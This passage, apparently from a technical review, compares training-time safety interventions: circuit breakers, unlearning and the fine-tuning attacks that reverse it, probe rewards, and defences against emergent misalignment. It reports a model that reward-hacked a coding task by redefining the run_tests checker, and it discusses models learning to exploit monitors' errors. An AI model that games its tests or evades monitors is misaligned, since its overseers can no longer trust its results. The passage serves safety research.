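L(retain) = ‖h − h₀‖.

If the original activation is (3, 4), then (4, −3) has a cosine of 0 with it and a loss of 0. Because the loss is the maximum of the cosine and 0, it doesn't push the activation further, to (−3, −4), where the cosine is −1. That activation points the opposite way along the same line, so a later layer could perhaps still read the content by reversing a sign.

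Training starts with the harmful term alone and gradually shifts weight to the retain term until the two are equal at the end. At step t of T, the harmful term has a weight of α · (1 − t/2T) and the retain term has a weight of α · t/2T.

A model that refuses a harmful request never produces the activations that go with answering it. Zou and colleagues therefore found it practical to delete the requests from the harmful examples and keep the answers. They also added refusals to the retain data for Llama-3-8B-Instruct so that it would keep refusing normally.

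Circuit breakers reduced the rate at which Llama complied with harmful requests from 38.1% to 3.8%, averaged over a range of attacks, and reduced Mistral-7B's rate from 76.7% to 9.8%. Conversation scores barely changed in either model (from 8.05 to 8.00 in Llama). Some of the largest reductions were for attacks that write the beginning of a harmful answer for the model, where Llama's rate fell from 84.9% to 3.3%. Refusal training gives little protection once an attacker has got past the opening refusal, but a circuit breaker can interrupt the answer later.

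### What fine-tuning brings back

These attacks altered prompts, input embeddings or activations, but an attacker with the weights can also fine-tune the model. Later experiments showed that this doesn't require specialized data. O'Brien and colleagues undid circuit breaking by fine-tuning on Wikipedia, and Jin and colleagues restored most of an RMU model's accuracy on biothreat questions by fine-tuning on ordinary text.

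Fine-tuning on the forgotten material itself is harder to interpret, because the model could simply be learning it again. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) uses a test that separates the two explanations:

1. Divide the facts into two sets that reveal as little as possible about each other, one with 80% of them and one with 20%.
2. Unlearn both sets.
3. Fine-tune the model on the larger set.
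4. Test it on the smaller set.

After RMU, the attack raised accuracy from 33.0% to 64.3% on questions about when events happened, and from 28.7% to 54.6% on cybersecurity questions. The fine-tuning data didn't contain the tested facts, so most of the recovery must have come from knowledge still in the weights. With two additions to RMU, called CIR and MCU, accuracy after the attack was only 33.7% and 43.3%, so not every method that works on activations has this weakness.

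*Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) applies similar reasoning to 18 concepts in a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, fine-tuning on paragraphs that discuss each concept but leave out the answers. It also tests sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for weights where small changes barely affect the loss. Adding this to RMU changed accuracy after relearning by about one point. The paper suggests that RMU trains too few layers to benefit.

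The choice of optimiser can also affect how easily fine-tuning reverses unlearning. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) compared AdamW with SOAP, an optimiser that uses the structure of each weight matrix. It unlearned a tenth of a dataset, then fine-tuned on a tenth of what the model had forgotten. Text forgotten through RMU came back more sharply with AdamW than with SOAP. SOAP had moved the activations on that text farther from their original values, a change that may take more fine-tuning to reverse.

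A model can also resist relearning because it has become bad at learning anything. Li, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Change Is Damage*, argue that some defences have this problem because they compare the defended model, after a simulated attack, with a reference from before the attack. The comparison then penalises useful learning along with damage. Their remedy applies the same weight change Δ to both models and minimises

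L(forget; defended + Δ) + λ · KL(reference + Δ ‖ defended + Δ),

with the KL divergence measured on retain data. Any change that Δ makes to both models cancels out. Across several unlearning methods, including RMU, this reduced recovery under harmful fine-tuning by about 30 percentage points on average and raised accuracy on new tasks by 3.5 points. When the reference didn't receive Δ, recovery was similarly low, but the model learned new tasks less well than it had without the defence.

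All these methods try to remove knowledge after the network has spread it through many layers. That is a reason to compare misdirection with suppression during pretraining.

### Giving a concept a place from the start

A loss on activations can also determine where a concept develops. Sparse Concept Anchoring does this by pulling the activations of a few labelled examples towards a chosen direction, whereas gradient routing controls the location by blocking updates. Fraser and Wielopolski (2025), in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, tested anchoring on a small autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. The inputs were RGB colours, and the concept was red.

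The network first scales its compressed representation z to length 1, so this method does change the forward pass slightly. The loss is then

L = ‖x − y‖² + λ₁ · average over pairs of (zᵢ · zⱼ)¹⁰⁰ + λ₂ · (1 − z · v),

where x is the colour, y is the reconstruction, and v is the direction reserved for red. The first term holds reconstruction in place. The second spreads the colours out, and its high exponent means that it affects only very similar representations: a cosine of 0.99 contributes 0.37, while one of 0.9 contributes almost nothing. The third applies only to examples labelled red and pulls them towards v. On average, 83 of 96,064 training examples had that label. Similar colours tend to have similar representations, so the unlabelled reds gathered around v as well.

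Removing the component along v from the activations raised the reconstruction error for pure red from 0 to 0.28, close to the 0.25 expected if the network output middle grey. The errors for six other colours, including cyan and purple, didn't change. Setting the weights of the red dimension to zero permanently removed the network's ability to reconstruct red, but also its ability to reconstruct cyan, the opposite colour, which had evidently come to depend on the same dimension.

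To prevent this, Fraser and Wielopolski added terms that push every colour out of the reserved dimension. They applied these most strongly early in training, to clear the dimension, and then strengthened the term that pulls red into it. Deleting the dimension now raised the error for red to 0.34 and left the other six colours intact.

These figures come from the most selective model among the best of 60 training runs. Deletion was much less consistent across runs than removing the component from the activations. The networks were tiny, with hidden layers of 10 or 16 units. Colours have clear labels and an obvious measure of similarity, but in language the same word can belong to several concepts, and a large model has many layers in which to place them. Fraser and Wielopolski suggest labelling whole passages and applying a weak pull to every token, but did not test this. The company Guide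 Labs says it used concept supervision in a language model with 8 billion parameters in 2026.

### Rewards read from activations

In reinforcement learning, activations can supply the reward, for example through a probe. A probe is a small classifier that estimates from a network's activations whether some property is present, such as a false statement. A model's activations sometimes encode such a property even when its text output is an unreliable guide to it.

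Goodfire used probes to reduce hallucination in Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, had the model write long factual answers and used Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, to label individual claims as supported or not. They trained two probes to find claims and flag the doubtful ones, and two more to judge whether the model had properly retracted or corrected a claim. Training then works as follows:

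1. The model writes an answer, and the first two probes flag a doubtful claim.
2. In a separate context, the model decides whether to maintain, retract or correct the claim, and writes a response.
3. A frozen copy of the original model reads the response, and a probe scores the copy's activations.
4. Reinforcement learning makes responses with high rewards more likely.

For a retraction or correction, the reward is

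r = legibility · relevance · probe(h₀),

where h₀ stands for the frozen copy's activations on the response. The original model judges legibility and relevance in words.

A model trained against a detector may learn to improve its score on the detector without changing its behaviour. If the probe read activations from the model being trained, the score could rise because the activations had shifted, even if the text was as wrong as before. When the probe reads a frozen copy of the model instead, the model being trained can raise the score only by writing different text. It could still learn to write text that the probe scores too highly, which is one reason to reward legibility and relevance as well.

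The complete system reduced hallucinations by 58%, but only 10 points of that came from the trained model making fewer false claims on its own. Another 35 points came from inserting retractions and corrections into the answer as the model wrote it, which made the rest of the answer more accurate. The last 13 came from resolving the flagged claims themselves, using the probes to choose the best of 32 attempts. Without the training, the same monitoring and inserted corrections reduced hallucinations by roughly 31%.

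Without inserted corrections, the trained model made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training, so it didn't improve by saying less. Most standard benchmark scores stayed about the same, though MMLU fell from 69.2 to 67.2. Computing the rewards for the first 300 steps cost about $3,800. Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini with web search would have cost about $344,000.

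Prasad and colleagues also checked whether the reward probes still worked on the trained model. They used the probes to pick the best of 32 responses, and the share of successful corrections and retractions was essentially the same with the original model's activations as with the trained model's. This suggests that 360 steps of training hadn't taught the model to evade the probes, but the check used a single training run, and they accept that further optimisation could change the result. Gemini supplied both the training labels and the final scores. The researchers audited its judgements by hand, but any errors they missed could affect the reward and the evaluation in the same way.

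## Experiments that compare levels directly

Most of the results so far come from separate experiments, each with its own model, data and tests, so they can't show whether, for example, a KL penalty works better than a steering vector. A few studies have tried methods from several levels on the same model and data. They cover emergent misalignment in fine-tuning, medical knowledge in pretraining, and reward hacking in reinforcement learning.

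### Emergent misalignment in fine-tuning

Kaczér and colleagues looked for a defence that a company could build into a service for fine-tuning its models on customers' data. The defence should prevent broad misalignment but still let the model learn any task from the customer's data. They counted narrow bad behaviour as part of the task, so a model trained on bad legal advice should still give bad legal advice.

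They used the same four sets of subtly harmful answers as in their test of the KL penalty. Besides the penalty, they tried LDIFS (which holds activations near their original values), preventative steering with an evil vector, and an inoculation prompt that calls the model evil and malicious. As a final defence, they mixed in safe examples (harmless requests with good answers) equal to 5% of the training data.

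They chose these safe examples either at random or by a perplexity gap, which compares how well aligned and misaligned models predict the same answer. If ℓ is a model's average loss per token on the answer, the score is

s = (ℓ(misaligned) − ℓ(aligned)) / (ℓ(aligned) + ε),

where ℓ(misaligned) is an average over several misaligned models and ε keeps very small losses from inflating the score. An answer with a loss of 1.5 under the misaligned models and 1.0 under the aligned one scores about 0.5. A high score means that misalignment makes the answer much less likely, so training on that answer should work against misalignment. The misaligned models came from the other three domains, because a company wouldn't have seen a new customer's data before. Many of the top-scoring answers were refusals, which made the trained model less coherent, so the final version left them out.

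The table shows the results for legal advice.

| Defence | Misaligned, general questions | Incoherent, general questions | Misaligned, legal questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.3% | 22.7% | 22.7% |
| KL penalty | 2.2% | 2.3% | 8.7% |
| LDIFS | 26.8% | 19.9% | 22.0% |
| Preventative steering | 1.0% | 5.7% | 3.9% |
| Inoculation prompt | 16.5% | 13.6% | 18.1% |
| Random safe data | 2.3% | 20.0% | 21.2% |
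| Selected safe data | 0.8% | 15.0% | 21.7% |

Only the safe data removed most of the broad misalignment while leaving the narrow behaviour nearly intact. Steering and the KL penalty suppressed both but gave far more coherent answers.

A small amount of safe data has a larger effect here than counter-examples have in the three-weight model, where one for every 20 pirate passages lowers pirate speech only from 1 to 0.95. The three-weight model can't distinguish the counter-examples from the pirate passages, so it can't produce the different outputs that each requires. A large model can fit both bad legal advice and good answers on other subjects, because they don't conflict in this way.

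The ranking changed in a larger model. For each defence, we can average the reduction in broad misalignment over the four datasets:

| Defence | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | 92% | 93% |
| Preventative steering | 97% | 98% |
| Inoculation prompt | 42% | 80% |
| Random safe data | 87% | 82% |
| Selected safe data | 94% | 87% |

Inoculation worked much better, while selected data did worse than the KL penalty. Increasing the selected data to 50% brought misalignment in the larger model below 0.5% on every dataset, but training took much more compute. Steering still reduced broad misalignment the most, but it now also blocked most of the narrow learning. On medical questions, for example, the share of misaligned answers fell from 64.3% to 3.2%.

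Safe answers written by the original model worked well in the 32-billion-parameter model. With 50% of this data, broad misalignment was at most 1.4% on any dataset, and almost no answers were incoherent. This fits the earlier evidence that training on a model's own answers disturbs its other behaviour less.

Each score comes from a single run. Kaczér and colleagues report two results for the KL penalty on legal advice at the same strength, 2.2% and 3.0% misaligned answers, so differences of about one percentage point mean little.

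The settings matter more. On insecure code, a KL strength of 0.03 instead of 0.1 kept broad misalignment at 0.5% and preserved nearly all of the narrow behaviour. On legal advice, the same weaker penalty left 18.4% of general answers misaligned. A company that doesn't know what its customers will upload can't tune the penalty for each dataset in advance. Weak steering on insecure code lowered misalignment to 0.7% but made 55% of the answers incoherent. The misalignment score excludes incoherent answers, so on its own it would have made this setting look good.

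#### Learning harmless tasks

A defence also has to let a model learn ordinary tasks. The hardest test for the KL penalty was arithmetic with redefined operators. When plus and times swapped meanings, ordinary fine-tuning reached 30.0% accuracy and steering reached 34.9%, but the model with the KL penalty stayed at 0%. With the usual meanings, the KL model scored 48.2%, compared with 37.0% for ordinary fine-tuning. The penalty therefore prevented the model from learning new meanings for the symbols but did not block arithmetic in general.

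On the Faroese questions, which required new knowledge but no reversal of existing behavior, the KL penalty did no harm. Steering helped most, raising average accuracy over five runs from 40.7% to 48.9%. Kaczér and colleagues can't explain the improvement.

Steering failed badly in reinforcement learning. GRPO alone raised accuracy on the grade-school mathematics test from 66.33% to 90.66%, but the model trained with the evil vector reached only 66.00% at a strength of 1 and 38.33% at a strength of 5. The inoculation prompt and the safe data did not reduce the gain from GRPO. These accuracies are averages over three runs, and results under steering varied a lot between runs.

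A likely cause is that the vector changes the model's answers, which are its training data in reinforcement learning. This experiment measured only mathematics, so it doesn't show whether any of the defences prevents misalignment from reinforcement learning.

#### A comparison with two general traits

Riché and colleagues object to tests that treat narrow bad advice as the behaviour to keep. A method that limits all generalisation does well on such a test, even though developers usually want useful habits to generalise. In their nine experiments, both the wanted and the unwanted trait could spread beyond the training data. One set of training answers, written in French, gave reckless advice about extreme sports, and the aim was a model that answered in French everywhere without becoming misaligned.

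In this comparison, the KL penalty did worst overall, even with the best of three strengths chosen for each experiment. Preventative steering and inoculation prompting were the best of the older methods. The results may also differ from those of Kaczér and colleagues because that team measured divergence on the fine-tuning data, while Riché and colleagues measured it on unrelated neutral conversations. A penalty on neutral conversations directly discourages the model from speaking French in them, which it was supposed to learn to do.

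### Medical knowledge in pretraining

Glarou and Jaggi used models with 113 million to 1.03 billion parameters to test whether medical knowledge is harder to restore after training against it than after filtering alone. Biology was the subject closest to medicine that they wanted to preserve.

A classifier ranked documents by medical content. The researchers removed the highest-ranked documents, which held 20% of all tokens, and kept the most medical quarter of the removed text for suppression. After every 50 ordinary training steps, the model took one step of gradient ascent on this text:

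θ ← θ + c · η · ∇L(medical).

This is ordinary training with the sign reversed, so it raises the loss. The constant c was normally 5, which made the step larger than an ordinary one. (The formula shows plain SGD, whereas the experiments used Muon and AdamW.)

The comparison included document filtering alone, token replacement, and document filtering followed by RMU after pretraining. For the largest model, the table shows how much each method increased loss on the correct answers to test questions, relative to an unfiltered model. The last column shows how much fine-tuning on medical papers each model needed to match the unfiltered model's loss on such papers, relative to the amount the document-filtered model needed.

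| Method | Medicine | Biology | General knowledge | Fine-tuning needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | +1.27 | +0.44 | +0.03 | 1 |
| Token replacement | +3.04 | +1.01 | +0.12 | 2.16 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | +4.69 | +1.13 | +0.16 | 1.47 |
| Document filtering with gradient ascent | +4.09 | +0.59 | +0.16 | 20.36 |

Before the fine-tuning attack, RMU appeared to remove the most medical knowledge. After a small amount of fine-tuning, it was hardly better than the filtering it was built on. A developer who tested the model only before fine-tuning would have chosen the wrong method.

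Gradient ascent also preserved biology better than RMU or token replacement in the largest model. In the smallest, it damaged biology more than any other method, and undoing it took only 3.05 times as much fine-tuning as undoing document filtering. That ratio rose to 4.07 at 224 million parameters, 13.53 at 521 million and 20.36 in the largest model. The last increase is harder to interpret because Glarou and Jaggi lowered c to 3 for that model.

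The three-weight model doesn't reproduce this resistance. Two ascent steps on output 2 (pirate speech) lower it from 0 to −0.44, but this lower starting point only increases the number of steps an attacker needs to bring it above 0.9 from 11 to 12. The large models must have changed in some other way that slows relearning, but the experiments don't identify the change.

#### When to start, and which optimiser history to use

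In the 521-million-parameter model, starting suppression late increased resistance but also raised the biology loss more. With the same number of ascent steps, starting after 60% of pretraining required 16.01 times as much fine-tuning as document filtering, compared with 13.53 times for starting at once, and raised the biology loss by 1.02 instead of 0.70. Glarou and Jaggi suggest that medicine and other subjects still share many features early in training, so ascent damages both. Larger models may separate them sooner, which would make an early start more practical.

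Keeping separate optimiser histories for ascent and ordinary training was essential. With a shared AdamW history, the 224-million-parameter model's loss on biology abstracts rose by 54.10, compared with 2.02 for separate histories. General loss was the same either way, so it did not reveal the damage. Sharing also made the suppression easier to undo. Medical loss was higher at first, but most of the extra loss disappeared within a few fine-tuning steps, and the attacker needed only 2.47 times as much fine-tuning as for filtering, compared with 3.35 times for separate histories.

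#### How much resistance this is

Even with the twentyfold advantage, undoing suppression in the largest model took only 2.09 million tokens, about 0.01% of the amount used in pretraining. The advantage also depends on the measure. When Glarou and Jaggi continued the attack to 0.08%, the suppressed model's loss on medical questions converged with that of the model trained with token replacement, though both losses stayed above that of the model trained with document filtering. An attacker who wants correct answers and is willing to train for longer would therefore face a smaller gap than the one in the table.

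Each model also comes from a single pretraining run. Combining gradient ascent with token replacement is an obvious next test, since each method seems to make a different kind of recovery harder.

### Reward hacking in reinforcement learning

*Steering RL Training* (2025) compares interventions on a coding task with a loophole. Qwen3-4B was given programming problems to solve, and a function called run_tests checked its code. The model could define its own run_tests, which then replaced the real one. Nobody told the model about this loophole, but it found it in every run after about 80 to 100 steps of GRPO. The trained models exploited it in about 79% of their answers.

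The researchers tried an inoculation prompt and two ways of handling answers that a monitor had flagged as hacks. A penalty subtracts the reward for correctness, while screening drops the answer from the training step. The two have different effects because GRPO uses rewards relative to the group's average. Suppose a group contains one correct answer, two hacks and one wrong answer, and correct answers and hacks each earn 1. The table shows each reward minus the average.

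| Answer | No intervention | Penalty | Screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | +0.25 | +0.75 | +0.50 |
| Each hack | +0.25 | −0.25 | dropped |
| Wrong | −0.75 | −0.25 | −0.50 |

With a penalty, training pushes against hacks. Screening only stops rewarding them.

Both methods worked well with a perfect monitor. Hacking fell to about 0% with the penalty and 0.9% with screening, and the models solved more problems than one trained without the loophole. The remaining hacks under screening probably came from answers that solved the problem correctly but also replaced the test function. Screening kept these answers, so training continued to reward replacing the test.

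When monitors made mistakes, choosing between screening and a penalty meant trading off less hacking against more coding ability. Across all the monitors, four screening runs ended with more than 20% hacking, compared with one penalty run, but screening preserved slightly more coding ability (by 2.3 points at the same monitor accuracy). When the monitor was a probe on the model's activations, the penalty eliminated hacking in all three runs, even though the probe was only 80% accurate. Inoculation gave inconsistent results, and the prompt that protected best against hacking also reduced coding ability most.

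#### More runs, different result

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) tested the same loophole again, with ten runs per method instead of three. This time, most runs that used a simple probe or language-model judge as the monitor ended in hacking despite the penalty.

Chance could explain part of the difference, since a method that fails in half of all runs would still produce three clean runs one time in eight. The probes also differed, with the 2025 one trained on examples of this loophole and the later one on other kinds of data. When Wong and colleagues trained a probe on hacks from the coding task itself, it suppressed hacking again. Their runs also lasted twice as many steps, which gave hacking more time to emerge.

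A monitor's accuracy before training was a poor predictor of success. Artificial monitors with random errors matched or outperformed real ones of similar accuracy, because a real monitor's errors follow patterns that a model can learn to exploit.

A monitor's random errors still affect how much a hack earns compared with an honest attempt. The coding task gave 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for code that ran. Wong and colleagues calculate that, with a monitor that is right 90% of the time and a model that solves 35% of the problems, a hack earns 0.8 points on average and an honest attempt about 1.25. If the problems were easy enough for the model to solve 60% of them, an honest attempt would earn about 2. This helps explain why adding easier problems reduced hacking.

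#### Other places to intervene

*Countdown-Code* (2026) compares penalties and inoculation with filtering the data used for fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. All three kept hacking below 20%, and inoculation suppressed it faster than penalties, but only penalties and filtering preserved the model's ability to do the task. With filtered data, hacking stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning, so a hack may be easiest to deal with before the model has learned it.

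A KL penalty can also help, depending on which tokens it covers. Wong and colleagues used KL regularisation in all their runs, and the models still learned to hack. *Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* penalises changes in the model's predictions for prompt tokens but not answer tokens. This is meant to preserve how the model represents the task without limiting how it solves it. Hacking stayed under 3% on three tasks where ordinary training produced rates of up to 100%, and accuracy was at least as good.

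### Selectivity, persistence and cost

The three main studies measure selectivity in different ways. Kaczér and colleagues checked whether a model still learned narrow bad advice, Glarou and Jaggi checked biology, and the reward-hacking studies checked coding ability. A method that scores well on one measure may fail another, as the KL penalty did when Riché and colleagues required the model to learn a habit that generalises.

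Only Glarou and Jaggi tested persistence by trying to reverse the intervention. Kaczér and colleagues did not fine-tune their defended models again, and the main reward-hacking results are for models at the end of training. RMU's quick collapse is a good reason to distrust any ranking based on finished models if they will be trained further.

The methods also differ in what the developer must supply:

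| Method | What the developer needs | Extra work |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | A trusted reference model | One more forward pass per example |
| Preventative steering | A named trait that the model can show | Under one GPU-hour to build the vector |
| Selected safe data | Models misaligned by other data | About 0.7 GPU-hours to score 10,000 examples, plus 5% more training data |
| Inoculation prompting | A description of the unwanted behaviour | Almost none |
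| Gradient ascent in pretraining | A classifier for the unwanted subject | One extra step in every 50 |
| Penalty or screening | A monitor that checks answers throughout training | About half an hour more on a three-hour run, for a probe |

Inoculation prompting's ranking varies the most. It was weak in a 7-billion-parameter model and much stronger in a 32-billion-parameter one. It was unreliable on one coding task, and on another it was effective but had significant drawbacks. Preventative steering ranks high in supervised fine-tuning but not in reinforcement learning. Gradient ascent worked against medical knowledge, but that is little evidence of how well it would work against emergent misalignment, where the unwanted behaviour doesn't depend on facts from one subject.

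Filtering and screening discard unwanted examples, while gradient ascent and penalties train the model to make them less likely. In settings as different as pretraining and reinforcement learning, making the examples less likely suppressed the unwanted behaviour more than discarding them did, but it also did more damage to the abilities the developer wanted to keep.
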